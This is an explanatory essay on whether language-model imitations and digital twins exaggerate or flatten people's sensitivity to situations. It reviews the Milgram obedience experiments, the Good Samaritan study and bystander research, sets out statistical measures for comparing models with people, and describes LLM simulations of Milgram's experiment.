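# Do language models imitating people reproduce or exaggerate the human response to situations?

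## How strongly do situations move people?

A language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. An imitation model is a language model prompted or trained to produce what a person, or a kind of person, would say or do. The prompt often includes a persona, which describes the person the model should imitate by giving details such as age, job or political leaning, and perhaps a page of biography. Developers build a digital twin to imitate one real individual, using that person's own answers, interviews or records.

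People may come to rely on an imitation because they trust the person it imitates. A hospital, for example, might build a digital twin of its most careful pharmacist, who has a long record of refusing unsafe prescriptions. The hospital needs to know whether the twin would hold steady where she would, such as when a senior doctor insists, the queue is long, or two colleagues have already signed. It also needs the twin to give way where she would, since a pharmacist who never adjusted to circumstances would be a poor one. An imitation can have too much or too little situational sensitivity, which is how much behaviour changes when the circumstances change and the person stays the same.

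We can tell whether a language model reproduces or exaggerates the human response to a situation only if we know how strong the human response is. The best-known measurements come from a few experiments in the 1960s and 1970s on obeying orders and helping strangers. Their samples were small, and psychologists still disagree about how to interpret the subjects' behavior.

### Obeying an experimenter

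In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven for what they believed was a memory study at Yale University. Each man drew lots with an accountant whom Milgram had trained to pose as a second volunteer. The draw was rigged so that the real subject was always the "teacher" and the accountant always the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat at a panel of 30 switches, which rose in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts and had labels running from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". He had to test the learner on word pairs and press the next switch up after every wrong answer, but the learner never actually received a shock from the switches.

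At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If a teacher balked, the experimenter gave up to four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session only if the teacher still refused after the fourth. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped there, nine more stopped between 315 and 375 volts, and 26 of the 40 continued to the highest voltage. Many of the 40 sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 laughed nervously.

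People who only read about Milgram's obedience experiment greatly underestimated how many participants would go up to 450 volts. Milgram gave 14 Yale psychology students a detailed description and asked them how 100 Americans would behave. They estimated that between 0 and 3 percent would reach 450 volts. Psychiatrists were even further off. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that the real rate was about 500 times their estimate. Milgram suspected that the students were too far removed from the actual situation, and a language model imitating people also has only a description to go on.

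Milgram ran 23 conditions in all, changing one or two features at a time. Haslam and colleagues checked the counts against his handwritten data sheets and pooled the 21 conditions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6 percent) did so, though the rate varied greatly between conditions.

| What changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch; the participant only reads the words | 37 of 40 |
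| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall only | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
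| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |

When subjects could choose the shock level themselves (bottom row), all but one stayed below the maximum, which counts against the idea that they enjoyed hurting people. Two defiant companions cut obedience from 25 to 4, while two eager ones raised it only from 25 to 29. When Haslam and colleagues entered 14 features of the conditions into one regression, eight independently predicted obedience, including explicit orders, the learner's closeness and the experimenter's distance. The prestige of the setting, which textbooks often emphasize, did not independently predict it. Together, the 14 features gave a Nagelkerke's R² of 0.30, where 1 would mean perfect prediction, so the conditions left much of the difference between those who obeyed and those who refused unexplained.

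These counts have a wide margin of error. Milgram ran one condition twice, changing only the actors, and 26 of 40 people obeyed the first time and 20 of 40 the second. By the usual formula, a result of 26 in 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 50 to 78 percent. A drop from 25 to 4 is much too large to be chance, but the drop from 26 to 19 when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport could be.

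Ethics committees have since made a full repeat of Milgram's experiment almost impossible, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated part of it. In one of Milgram's conditions the learner first protests aloud at 150 volts, and 79 percent of the subjects who went past that point continued to the end. Burger therefore took 70 adults to 150 volts and stopped. *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter by Uzelac and Yang, reports that 70 percent were ready to continue, against 82.5 percent in Milgram's condition, a difference that could be due to chance. If 79 percent of those people had also continued to the end, about 55 percent of all participants would have reached 450 volts, but nobody can check that assumption. Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse, and they continued as often as the rest. This fits poorly with Milgram's finding that defiant peers reduce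 obedience, although Milgram used two such peers and a much longer session.

Other laboratories have found far less refusal. Uzelac and Yang report that only 10 percent of participants failed to comply fully when Polish researchers used Burger's shortened procedure in 2015. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that its experimenter had tested about 800 volunteers in studies of coercive instructions, some with real shocks, and that 27 of them disobeyed her. So there is no single human obedience rate for a model to match. A more useful yardstick is the change in obedience between two conditions that the same team ran in the same way.

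*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports an archival analysis in which many subjects went along because they had seen through the cover story, while those who believed it were more willing to stop. Milgram had written that nearly all his subjects were convinced, and on average they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.42 on a 14-point scale. These accounts could both be partly true, since a man who has just pressed the last switch may not want to admit that he thought the shocks were fake, or that he thought they were real. Disbelief may also have differed between conditions, as Haslam and colleagues mention notes in which Milgram himself doubted that people could take some of the conditions seriously. If it did, the differences in the table are not due to pressure alone.

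The newest evidence comes from David Kaposi and David Sumeghy, who listened to recordings of 136 complete sessions from four conditions close to the standard one. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports their findings. For every shock, the teacher had to complete a sequence of five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever, and read out the correct answer. No fully obedient subject followed this procedure throughout. On average, they broke it in 48.4 percent of their sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, which made a wrong answer certain. Subjects who quit broke it in 30.6 percent of the sequences they completed before quitting.

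Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the memory study had effectively collapsed, and that the experimenter, by letting the violations pass, put people in a situation closer to coercion than to willing obedience. Their finding is a problem for "engaged followership", a rival account favoured by Uzelac and Yang, in which subjects carried on because they identified with the scientific purpose. People devoted to a memory experiment would presumably let the learner hear the question. But the gap between the two groups may partly reflect how long people stayed rather than what sort of people they were, because violations rose sharply as the protests grew louder, and anyone who quit early missed that stretch. It is also impossible to tell from the tapes whether people were panicking or indifferent.

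This changes the description of the situation people were in, but not how many of them pressed the last switch. Haslam and colleagues add that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prods. Any simulation must start from the printed procedure, which is tidier and probably gentler than what actually happened.

### Passing by

Being late puts much less pressure on people than a stern experimenter does. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent Princeton Theological Seminary students, one at a time, to another building to record a short talk. Some had to speak about careers for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after two religious officials have passed him by. Before they left, an assistant told some students that they were already late, some that the next assistant was ready for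 them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley doorway, who coughed and groaned as they went by.

Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered some kind of help, compared with 45 percent of those who were due right then and 10 percent of those who were late. This is one of the most quoted results in social psychology, but the study had only 40 participants. The percentages and averages fit groups of 8, 22 and 10, so the 10 percent is one student, and the true rate among hurried seminarians could plausibly be anything from 2 to 40 percent. We can be reasonably confident that being in a hurry reduced helping, but not about how much.

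Of the students preparing a talk on the Good Samaritan, 53 percent helped, against 29 percent of those preparing a talk on careers. Popular accounts say the topic made no difference. Darley and Batson could not distinguish the gap from chance, but with so small a sample, that is little evidence either way. Scores on their questionnaires about religious outlook had correlations with helping of −.03, −.03 and .06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation, compared with −.37 for hurry. But every subject was a seminarian, and a trait is unlikely to predict much among people who are so alike.

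Personality did show in how students helped. Among the 16 who offered aid, students with strongly orthodox beliefs tended to insist on their own plan, such as taking the man for coffee, however often he declined. Students who regarded religion as an open search made more tentative offers and listened to his answer. Darley and Batson argued that the situation controls whether people stop because they decide that instantly, while deciding how to help leaves time for character to have an effect. They also warned against concluding that the late students were callous. Some had not taken in what they saw until an interviewer asked about it. Others arrived visibly upset because they had had to choose between helping a stranger and getting to an assistant who was waiting for them.

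John Darley had already worked with Bibb Latané in 1968 to study another circumstance, the presence of other people. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes the set-up. A student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were actually recordings. One of them then seemed to have an epileptic seizure. The student could not find out what the others were doing. Of the students who believed that they alone could hear the victim, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62 percent with one other supposed listener and 31 percent with four. Darley and Latané explained the drop by diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could.

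These percentages describe individual listeners, so the victim's chance of getting help has to be calculated separately. If five real listeners had each acted independently with a probability of .31, the chance that at least one would act would have been 1 − .69⁵, or about .84. With two listeners at .62 each, it would have been about .86. The victim would have been about as likely to get help in every group size, even though each individual was much less likely to give it in larger groups.

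The later evidence fits that reading. In 1981 Latané and Steve Nida pooled the research. According to Barleben and O'Mahony, people helped more often alone than in company in 48 of the 56 comparisons, at rates of about 75 percent alone and under 53 percent in company. That effect is solid but much smaller than the fall from 85 to 31 percent. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues found the effect weaker in dangerous emergencies, where the need is plain and other bystanders can provide support. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. The footage contradicts the popular lesson that crowds stand and watch. It does not refute the laboratory finding, because it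 measures whether at least one person helped, and because the people in the street could see each other.

People's responses also depend on who the others involved are to them. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a British experiment in which Manchester United supporters wrote about their love of the team and then came across a jogger who had fallen. They helped him more often when he wore a United shirt than when he wore a Liverpool shirt or a plain one. When supporters wrote instead about being football fans in general, they helped him as often in a Liverpool shirt as in a United one, but still less often in a plain shirt. The scene was identical in both versions, but a few minutes of writing had changed who they counted as one of their own. A full description of a situation therefore has to include what it means to the person in it.

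### From the average to one person

In almost all of these experiments, each subject met one condition, once. A treatment effect, the difference in average behaviour between two conditions, therefore describes groups. In the experiments with the crying learner, 62.5 percent of subjects obeyed when the experimenter was in the room and 22.5 percent obeyed when he was on the telephone. Ignoring sampling error, at least 40 percent of people would obey in the first case and refuse in the second, but the share who would refuse in both could be anywhere from 15 to 37.5 percent. The experimenter's presence makes no difference to those people, and the hospital's pharmacist may well be one of them. If so, an imitation of her that reproduced the average drop of 40 points would be wrong about her even though it matched the public.

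The size of these effects also looks different on the scale that personality researchers use. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel had observed that a person's score on a trait questionnaire seldom correlated above about .30 with what the person did in a particular situation, and many readers inferred that situations must account for the rest. David Funder and Daniel Ozer tested the inference in 1983 by turning the classic situational effects into correlations as well. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

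r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p(1 − p))),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two conditions and p is the rate overall. For the experimenter present and absent, p₁ is .625, p₂ is .225 and p is .425, which gives an r of about .40. Funder and Ozer's values for obedience, hurry and the number of bystanders all came out near that figure. The most famous demonstrations of situational power are thus only a little stronger, on this scale, than the trait correlations that critics had dismissed as feeble.

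Their result is a useful corrective, but it doesn't measure well how much situations matter in general. A correlation grows with the contrast between the conditions an experimenter chooses, and Milgram's contrasts were extreme. It shrinks when the participants are alike, as the seminarians were. A correlation of .40 is also substantial in practice, since it can mean that 70 percent of people do something in one condition and 30 percent do it in the other.

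Learning how individuals respond to situations requires observing the same person many times. In 2001, William Fleeson had people record, several times a day for two to three weeks, how talkative, careful or friendly they were being at that moment. The typical person showed nearly the full range of each trait, and introverts were often outgoing. Yet each person's average hardly changed from one stretch of days to another. Fleeson therefore describes a trait as a distribution of behaviour with a stable centre. The width of that distribution was also a lasting characteristic of each person, and for extraversion it partly reflected how strongly the person reacted to cues in the situation. People thus reliably differ in their sensitivity to situations, and a model imitating someone could match that person's average behaviour while getting their sensitivity wrong. Fleeson's subjects were describing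 their own behaviour on ordinary days, so we can't infer from his findings what any of them would have done in Milgram's obedience experiment.

Mischel later revised his view that traits predict little. He, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright had observers follow children through a summer camp and record how each child behaved in five recurring situations, such as being teased by a peer or warned by an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive overall and still differ in a stable way, one lashing out when other children teased him and the other when adults told him off. Mischel and Shoda's 1995 theory of personality builds on these if-then profiles, which are stable patterns in how a person's behavior changes from one kind of situation to another. Variation that looks like inconsistency when behavior is averaged may therefore be what is most distinctive about a person. The profiles were only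 moderately stable, though, and observers needed many hours with each child to detect them. The makers of a digital twin usually have far less information about each person.

Some philosophers drew a more radical conclusion from the obedience and helping experiments. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that we habitually attribute to character what circumstances explain better, and that character traits as ordinarily understood may not exist. John Doris argued more narrowly in *Lack of Character* (2002) that people have lasting dispositions, but mostly ones tied to particular kinds of situation, and that the broad honesty or compassion moral philosophers describe is rare. The main reply, from Rachana Kamtekar and Gopal Sreenivasan among others, is that the experiments test for the wrong kind of consistency. On this view, which goes back to Aristotle, a virtuous person judges what each occasion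 calls for and so doesn't always behave the same way. The seminarian who hurried past was failing one person in order to keep a commitment to another, and his behavior on a single afternoon can't show whether he is kind. Defenders add that Aristotle never thought virtue was common, and that 14 of Milgram's 40 participants did refuse. The reply seems right about what the experiments can prove, but it doesn't resolve Doris's practical worry. If steadiness is uncommon, good conduct in easy conditions is weak evidence of good conduct under pressure, and most of what people know about those they trust comes from easy conditions.

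## How can a model's sensitivity be compared with a person's?

To compare a person's response to circumstances with a model's, we have to separate the effect of the situation from everything else that shapes behaviour. Statisticians do this by writing each observed response as a sum:

Y = μ + P + S + PS + W + E

Here μ is the average response over all people and situations. The person effect P is how far this person's responses usually lie above or below that average, and the situation effect S is how far this situation shifts people's responses in general. The person-by-situation effect PS is this person's own reaction to this situation, beyond P and S. The wording effect W is a shift from details of phrasing or layout that don't change the situation described. E is noise, or whatever changes when the same person meets the same situation again.

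Suppose people rate their anxiety at 4 out of 10 on average, Anna usually rates hers one point higher, and funerals raise ratings by two points on average. We would expect Anna to report 7 at a funeral. If she reports 9, the extra two points are her own reaction to funerals plus noise. If the extra points appear at every funeral, they are part of her if-then profile.

The person-by-situation term can be large. In the 1960s the psychologists Endler and Hunt asked people how anxious they would feel in situations such as giving a speech or receiving a police summons. Across 22 samples, person-by-situation effects accounted for 17 percent of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), person effects for 8 percent and situation effects for 7 percent, according to *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (2016). A difference can be reliable even if it accounts for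 a small share of the variance. *Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* (1975) reports that the same questionnaire had a reliability of .95, where 1 is perfect, while only 5 percent of its variance came from differences between people. It ranked people very consistently, but the total variance also included variation between situations and between kinds of reaction, such as a racing heart.

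The same sum describes an imitation model's output, with a persona or digital twin in place of the person. Because a model can get one term right and another wrong, a comparison has to cover the size of the average treatment effect, the situation's share of the total variance, each individual's if-then profile, and the influence of irrelevant wording. Published validations often cover less. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers validate simulated studies. Some researchers compare only the direction and statistical significance of effects, while others look at effect sizes, the accuracy of individual predictions or the distribution of answers.

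### The size of the average effect

The amplification ratio compares treatment effects in their original units:

A = (change in the model's average between two conditions) / (change in the human average)

A ratio above 1 means that the model exaggerates the human response, a ratio between 0 and 1 means that the model flattens that response, and a negative ratio means that the model's response changed in the opposite direction from people's. In Milgram's condition where the learner cried out and the experimenter was in the room, 25 of 40 people obeyed. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, 9 of 40 did, a drop of 40 percentage points. If a researcher ran both conditions with simulated participants, which are model outputs that each stand in for one subject, and obedience fell by 60 points, the ratio would be 60/40, or 1.5.

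The human figure in that ratio is uncertain. With 40 people in each condition, the 95 percent interval for the human drop runs from about 20 to 60 points, so if the model's drop is exactly 40, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 2. Running the model thousands more times would not narrow that range. A high correlation between simulated and human effects across many experiments cannot replace the ratio either, because if a model doubled every effect, its effects would still correlate perfectly with the human ones.

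Researchers often report a standardised effect size, which is the treatment effect divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual responses. This puts different scales on a common footing, but it can make a model look more sensitive than it is. As an illustration, suppose that people's answers rise by 0.5 between two conditions and the model's answers also rise by 0.5. If the spread is 1.0 among people and 0.5 among simulated participants, the standardised effects are 0.5 and 1.0. The model appears twice as sensitive, although its average moved by exactly the right amount. Variance compression, where simulated participants differ from one another less than real people do, produces the whole discrepancy. In general,

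standardised effect in the model / standardised effect in people = A × (human spread / model spread).

Compression of roughly this size does occur. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that twins running on GPT-4.1 had a median spread 63 percent as wide as the human one, which by itself would make a standardised effect about 1.6 times as large.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared standardised effects between people and their digital twins in 12 behavioural experiments. The twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. In a test of whether people neglect background probabilities, the human effect was 0.851 and the twins' was 3.846. It is impossible to tell from those two numbers alone how much of the gap comes from a larger shift between conditions and how much from a smaller spread of answers. In another experiment,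 on choices between gambles, every twin gave the same answer in both conditions. The twins' standardised effect was undefined because there was no spread to divide by, but the amplification ratio was zero.

### The situation's share

The situation may account for a larger share of the total variance in a model than in people because the model overreacts to situations, or because it has little information about the person it is imitating. A higher share therefore doesn't show that the model overreacts. Even a model with an amplification ratio of exactly 1 could still seem to respond almost entirely to circumstances and very little to who the person is.

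In another illustration with invented numbers, person effects and situation effects each have a variance of 1 and nothing else matters, so the situation accounts for 50 percent of the variance in behaviour. An ideal predictor, meaning one with the smallest possible squared error given its information, has a full description of the situation but can recover only a quarter of the person variance. For the part it cannot recover, it predicts the average, because any other prediction would add error. Its predictions therefore have a situation variance of 1 and a person variance of 0.25. The situation accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the variance in these predictions, even though they change between situations by exactly as much as people's behaviour does.

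The gap widens in the more realistic case where responses also include person-by-situation effects and noise. If these also had a variance of 1 each, the situation would account for only 25 percent of the variance in people. For a predictor with no information about these effects or the noise, it would still account for 80 percent of the variance in predictions.

This reasoning assumes that the predictor can give an average or a probability. A predictor that must answer yes or no, and always gives the likelier answer, can also exaggerate the human response. If it had no information about individuals, it would predict that everyone obeys with Milgram's experimenter in the room, where 62.5 percent did, and that nobody obeys by telephone, where 22.5 percent did. The predicted drop would be 100 points, 2.5 times the human drop of 40. If the human rate fell from 90 to 60 percent, the same predictor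 would show no drop.

Developers can restore the missing spread by drawing answers at random instead of always taking the best guess. In the illustration, random draws with a variance of 0.75 bring the variance between individuals back to 1. But the draws have no connection to the person whom the model is imitating, so they make the individual predictions worse:

| Illustration | People | Ideal predictor | Ideal predictor plus random draws |
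|---|---|---|---|
| Situation variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance between individuals | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Situation's share | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Correlation with the real person effects | | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average squared error | | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Ahn and colleagues demonstrated the same separation with real data. They took a model's predictions for participants in a set of studies and shuffled them at random among the people in each study. This left the average and spread of the predictions for each question unchanged, but the share of people's deviations from the average answer that the predictions explained fell from 4.44 percent to at most 0.036 percent. They also examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on people's earlier answers. Its predictions had 93 percent of the spread of human answers, but they captured less of what was particular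 to each person than the original model's predictions did.

Real models also depart from the ideal predictor in a way that lowers the situation's share. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from 31 attributes of one respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared the model's answers to 15 attitude questions with that respondent's own. The attributes explained 19.2 percent of the variance in the real respondents' answers, so the answers of an ideal predictor given the same attributes would vary by about that much. The models' answers varied more with the persona, by 61.7 percent of the human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 46.8 percent for GPT-5-mini, both released in 2025. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona-driven variation exceeded the total variation among real respondents. In GPT-5-mini, about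 two-thirds of the persona-driven variation on that question depended on a single line of the persona, about following rules.

Suchecki and Florès did not vary the situation, but their result shows how exaggerating the persona's effect could offset a model's missing individual variation. If a model in the illustration gave the persona three times its proper variance, 0.75 instead of 0.25, the situation's share would be 57 percent, close to the human 50 percent, although the model would have no more information about anyone. Repeated runs of GPT-5-mini did not supply the missing variation either. They added only 12 percent as much variation as the attributes left unexplained in people.

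The shares of variance also depend on which people and situations a researcher includes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), where the personas had low, moderate or high intensity, persona explained 92.3 percent of the variance in self-reports. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), which tested judgment in described scenarios, persona explained about 3.7 percent and the scenario about 39 percent. Personas written to be far apart account for more of the variance than similar ones, so the two results are compatible. A model's share can be compared with a human share only when the people and the personas modelled on them have faced the same situations.

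### One person's pattern

Milgram's standard result, in which 26 of 40 men obeyed to the end, fits two different populations. In a wavering population, everyone obeys with probability 0.65 on any given day. In a divided population, 65 percent of people always obey and the rest never do. Testing each person once would give the same results for both, including the same margin of error. Testing each person twice would distinguish them, because everyone in the divided population would act the same way both times, but only 0.65² + 0.35², or about 54.5 percent, of the wavering population would. The yes-or-no outcome has a variance of 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275, in both populations, but this variance comes entirely from noise in the wavering population and entirely from stable differences between people in the divided one.

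This difference matters a great deal for a digital twin. Every person in the wavering population has a 65 percent chance of obeying, and knowing more about someone would not improve the prediction. In the divided population, each person either always obeys or always refuses, so the 65 percent only reflects our uncertainty about which kind of person we are dealing with. If the hospital's pharmacist always refuses unsafe orders, a twin that obeyed in 65 of 100 runs would be wrong about her in those 65 runs.

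Uncertainty about a person is therefore different from her own variability. Learning more about her can reduce our uncertainty, but it will not make her steady if she really does waver. Repeated runs of a model can give the same 65 percent in either case. A developer could make the twin steadier by filling in the missing traits at random once and keeping them fixed, but the twin would then consistently imitate some other plausible pharmacist.

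With only two situations, a person's if-then profile reduces to one number, which is how much her response changes between them. Ideally, we would check whether the people who change most have twins that change most, and by the right amount. Wang and colleagues had to use a less direct test because each person saw only one condition. They subtracted the condition's average from each person's response and from the twin's, then correlated the remainders. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the standardised effect was 0.761 in people and 0.941 in twins, but this correlation was 0.003. The twins came fairly close to the average effect but gave almost no information about who responded more or less than average.

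In an experiment on whether people give too much weight to proportions, by contrast, the twins' average effect had the wrong sign, but the correlation was .260, the highest of the 12. Even that correlation would not show that the twins had captured anyone's if-then profile. Subtracting the condition's average from a person's response leaves both the person's general tendency and their reaction to that condition, and a twin might have picked up only the tendency.

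Separating a person's stable reactions from noise requires asking the same questions more than once. Ahn and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. After removing each question's average, they attributed 6.4 percent of the remaining variance to a person's general tendency to answer high or low, 54.8 percent to stable reactions to particular questions, and 38.8 percent to noise. Questions are not situations, so these figures do not measure if-then profiles directly, but they suggest that much of the difference between people lies in how each person reacts to particular circumstances.

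### Irrelevant wording

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied both personas and prompt wording in *The Unsampled Truth* to compare their effects on the same scale. They took five personas and wrote or adapted five equivalent versions each of the persona text, the instruction, the question and the answer labels, which gave 625 prompts for every persona and question. They ran these on 13 small models with up to 14 billion parameters. On a standard personality questionnaire, equivalent prompts typically shifted the answers by half a point to one point on a five-point scale. For many questions, wording and format explained more of the variation than the persona did. However, five personas are a small sample, and larger models may be less sensitive to these changes.

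When measuring situational sensitivity, it is important to compare the effect of the wording with the effect of the treatment. A phrase that raises every answer by the same amount cancels out when we subtract one condition from the other, but a phrase that changes the response to the condition does not. Suppose people's obedience drops by 40 points between conditions, while a model's drops by 20 under one phrasing and by 60 under another. The ratio of the model's drop to people's averages 1, even though it is 0.5 under the first phrasing and 1.5 under the second.

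The effect of rewording a prompt can vary widely between simulated experiments. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports tests on two studies with Mistral Nemo and DeepSeek V3.2. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the evaluation score by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points, always less than changing the design of the simulated participants did. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats equivalent prompts as a random sample from all the prompts a researcher might have written. On that assumption, averaging results over four independent wordings cuts the variance due to wording to a quarter. Averaging over prompts does not remove the effect of the choice of model.

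People are sensitive to phrasing too, as the framing experiment shows, so researchers should test the alternative wordings on people before they count a model's reaction as an error. Changing "please continue" to "you must continue" puts different pressure on the listener, which changes the situation as well as the wording.

### The ideal design

To measure all of these terms together, researchers would need to put each person and their digital twin through the same set of situations, each more than once. For example, 200 pharmacists could review prescriptions in calm conditions, with a long queue, with a senior doctor insisting, and after two colleagues had signed. Each pharmacist would review several different prescriptions in every situation, in a varied order and with some weeks between sessions. Developers would build the twins beforehand, without using any of these responses, and run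 each twin on the same cases in several equivalent wordings. The researchers could then estimate every term for both people and twins, and check whether each twin's responses changed when its own pharmacist's did.

People need to be measured repeatedly in each situation because each person's movement is a difference between two noisy measurements. Suppose that people's true movements have a variance of 1 and each measurement adds noise with a variance of 1. With one measurement per situation, the observed movements have a variance of 3, and only a third of that comes from true movement. Even a perfect twin would correlate with them at no more than about .58. Four measurements per situation would raise that limit to about .82. Without an estimate of test-retest consistency, which is how closely people repeat their own responses, we could mistake a good twin for a poor one.

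People are much harder to test repeatedly than models. A developer can start every run of a twin afresh, but a person who has been through Milgram's experiment knows the trick, and one who refused once might refuse again just to be consistent. Researchers would have to use milder pressures and new scenes that are equally demanding. Twin-2K-500 provides some of the repeated measurements this design needs, since its participants answered many questions twice. In many of its experiments, however, each participant met only one condition, so researchers cannot tell from the data how much that person's response would have changed in the other.

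## Do simulated participants obey more than people did?

Researchers have restaged Milgram's obedience experiment with language models in two ways. Some ask a model to write what a named participant did, while others put the model itself in the teacher's place and record whether it agrees to press the next switch. Only the first method directly tests how well a model imitates people. The two methods can give different results, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests might refuse every shock as itself and still write an accurate account of a man who went to 450 volts.

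### Simulating a named participant

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023; first released in 2022) followed Milgram's procedure closely, using text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation. The prompts identified each simulated participant only by a title and surname, such as Ms. Wagner or Mr. Lopez. The study took ten common surnames from each of five racial groups in US census data and paired each with both Mr. and Ms., which gave 100 participants.

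Each simulation began with a text presented as a record of the participant's actions in a study of memory and learning. It described Yale University, the drawing of lots, the straps and the 30 switches, as Milgram had reported them. At each step, a program added a few lines giving the current voltage, the experimenter's position and the learner's latest answer. It then wrote the participant's name on a new line, and the model completed the sentence. At the lowest level, for instance, the model continued "Mr. Lopez" with "shocks the learner with a slight shock of 15 volts". The model received the whole record each time, so a participant's earlier actions could influence later ones.

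Because the model could write anything, Aher and colleagues needed a separate step to classify each action. They put the first sentence of the model's text into two new prompts, each an experimenter's note for the same model to complete. One note recorded whether the participant had stopped the experiment, and the other whether he had delivered the shock. If the model gave "did stop" a higher probability than the alternative, the session ended. If it gave "did not shock" a higher probability, the program added the next of Milgram's four prods and repeated the shock level. Participants who still refused after the last prod counted as having quit.

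Of the 100 simulated participants, 75 obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40, or 65 percent. The standard error of the ten-point gap is

√(0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/40) ≈ 0.087,

so the 95 percent interval is about 10 ± 17 points. The model's true rate could be 7 points below the human one or 27 points above it. Most of this uncertainty comes from Milgram's small sample, and even an unlimited number of simulations would only reduce the margin to about 15 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model exaggerated obedience, but it is also too imprecise to show a close match.

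The simulated participants matched people less closely in when they refused than in how many refused. Of the 25 simulated participants who refused, 18 gave their last shock at 300 volts and quit when the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. In Milgram's experiment, 5 of the 14 men who refused stopped there. As shares of everyone still taking part, these are fairly close (18 of 98 and 5 of 40). But of the 35 men who went past 300 volts, nine refused over the next five switches, while only five of the 80 simulated participants who got that far refused at any later point. That gap of about 20 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

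Some of the simulated refusals are also doubtful. Aher and colleagues list the last sentence of each of the 25 records that ended early, and in eight of them the participant does not clearly refuse. One "looks to the experimenter who nods", others call for the experimenter or check with him, and two are about to give the shock when the experimenter stops them. Milgram's experimenter would have told these participants to continue. If all eight had then gone to 450 volts, obedience would have been 83 percent, 18 points higher than among Milgram's participants and slightly more than the margin of error. The 83 percent is an upper limit, since some of the eight would probably have quit anyway.

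The records are not always coherent either. Mr. Lopez ran out of the room in a panic at 405 volts, but the program moved on to 420 volts and the experimenter kept prodding him. We also cannot tell whether Ms. Wagner would obey consistently, because Aher and colleagues ran each name only once.

They also worried that the model's training data included accounts of Milgram's experiment, so they wrote a new scenario with the same structure. The participant believes he is helping to find out which voices keep a sleepy driver awake. The driver is strapped into a simulator, and whenever she drives dangerously, the participant must press a button that briefly submerges her chamber in water. After the 20th submersion she pulls over and honks her horn, and after the 22nd she makes no more noise. Again 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end. Twelve stopped after the 20th submersion and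 seven after the 22nd, so many of the refusals came when the driver's behaviour changed.

Nobody has run the driver experiment on people, so there is no human rate to compare with its 75 percent obedience rate. The classification was also less reliable in this experiment, because at least three of the 25 records counted as refusals end with the participant pressing the submersion button.

In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) repeated the Milgram simulation with three newer models, replacing the surnames with "The Teacher" and running each version 50 times. The participants simulated by DeepSeek-V3 behaved much like Milgram's and rarely withdrew before the learner began pounding. Those simulated by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B began to withdraw earlier. In all three models, withdrawals rose sharply just after the pounding began. Overall, the older GPT-3 model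 had matched people better. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the newer models' additional training on human feedback may be responsible, or that the surnames had helped GPT-3.

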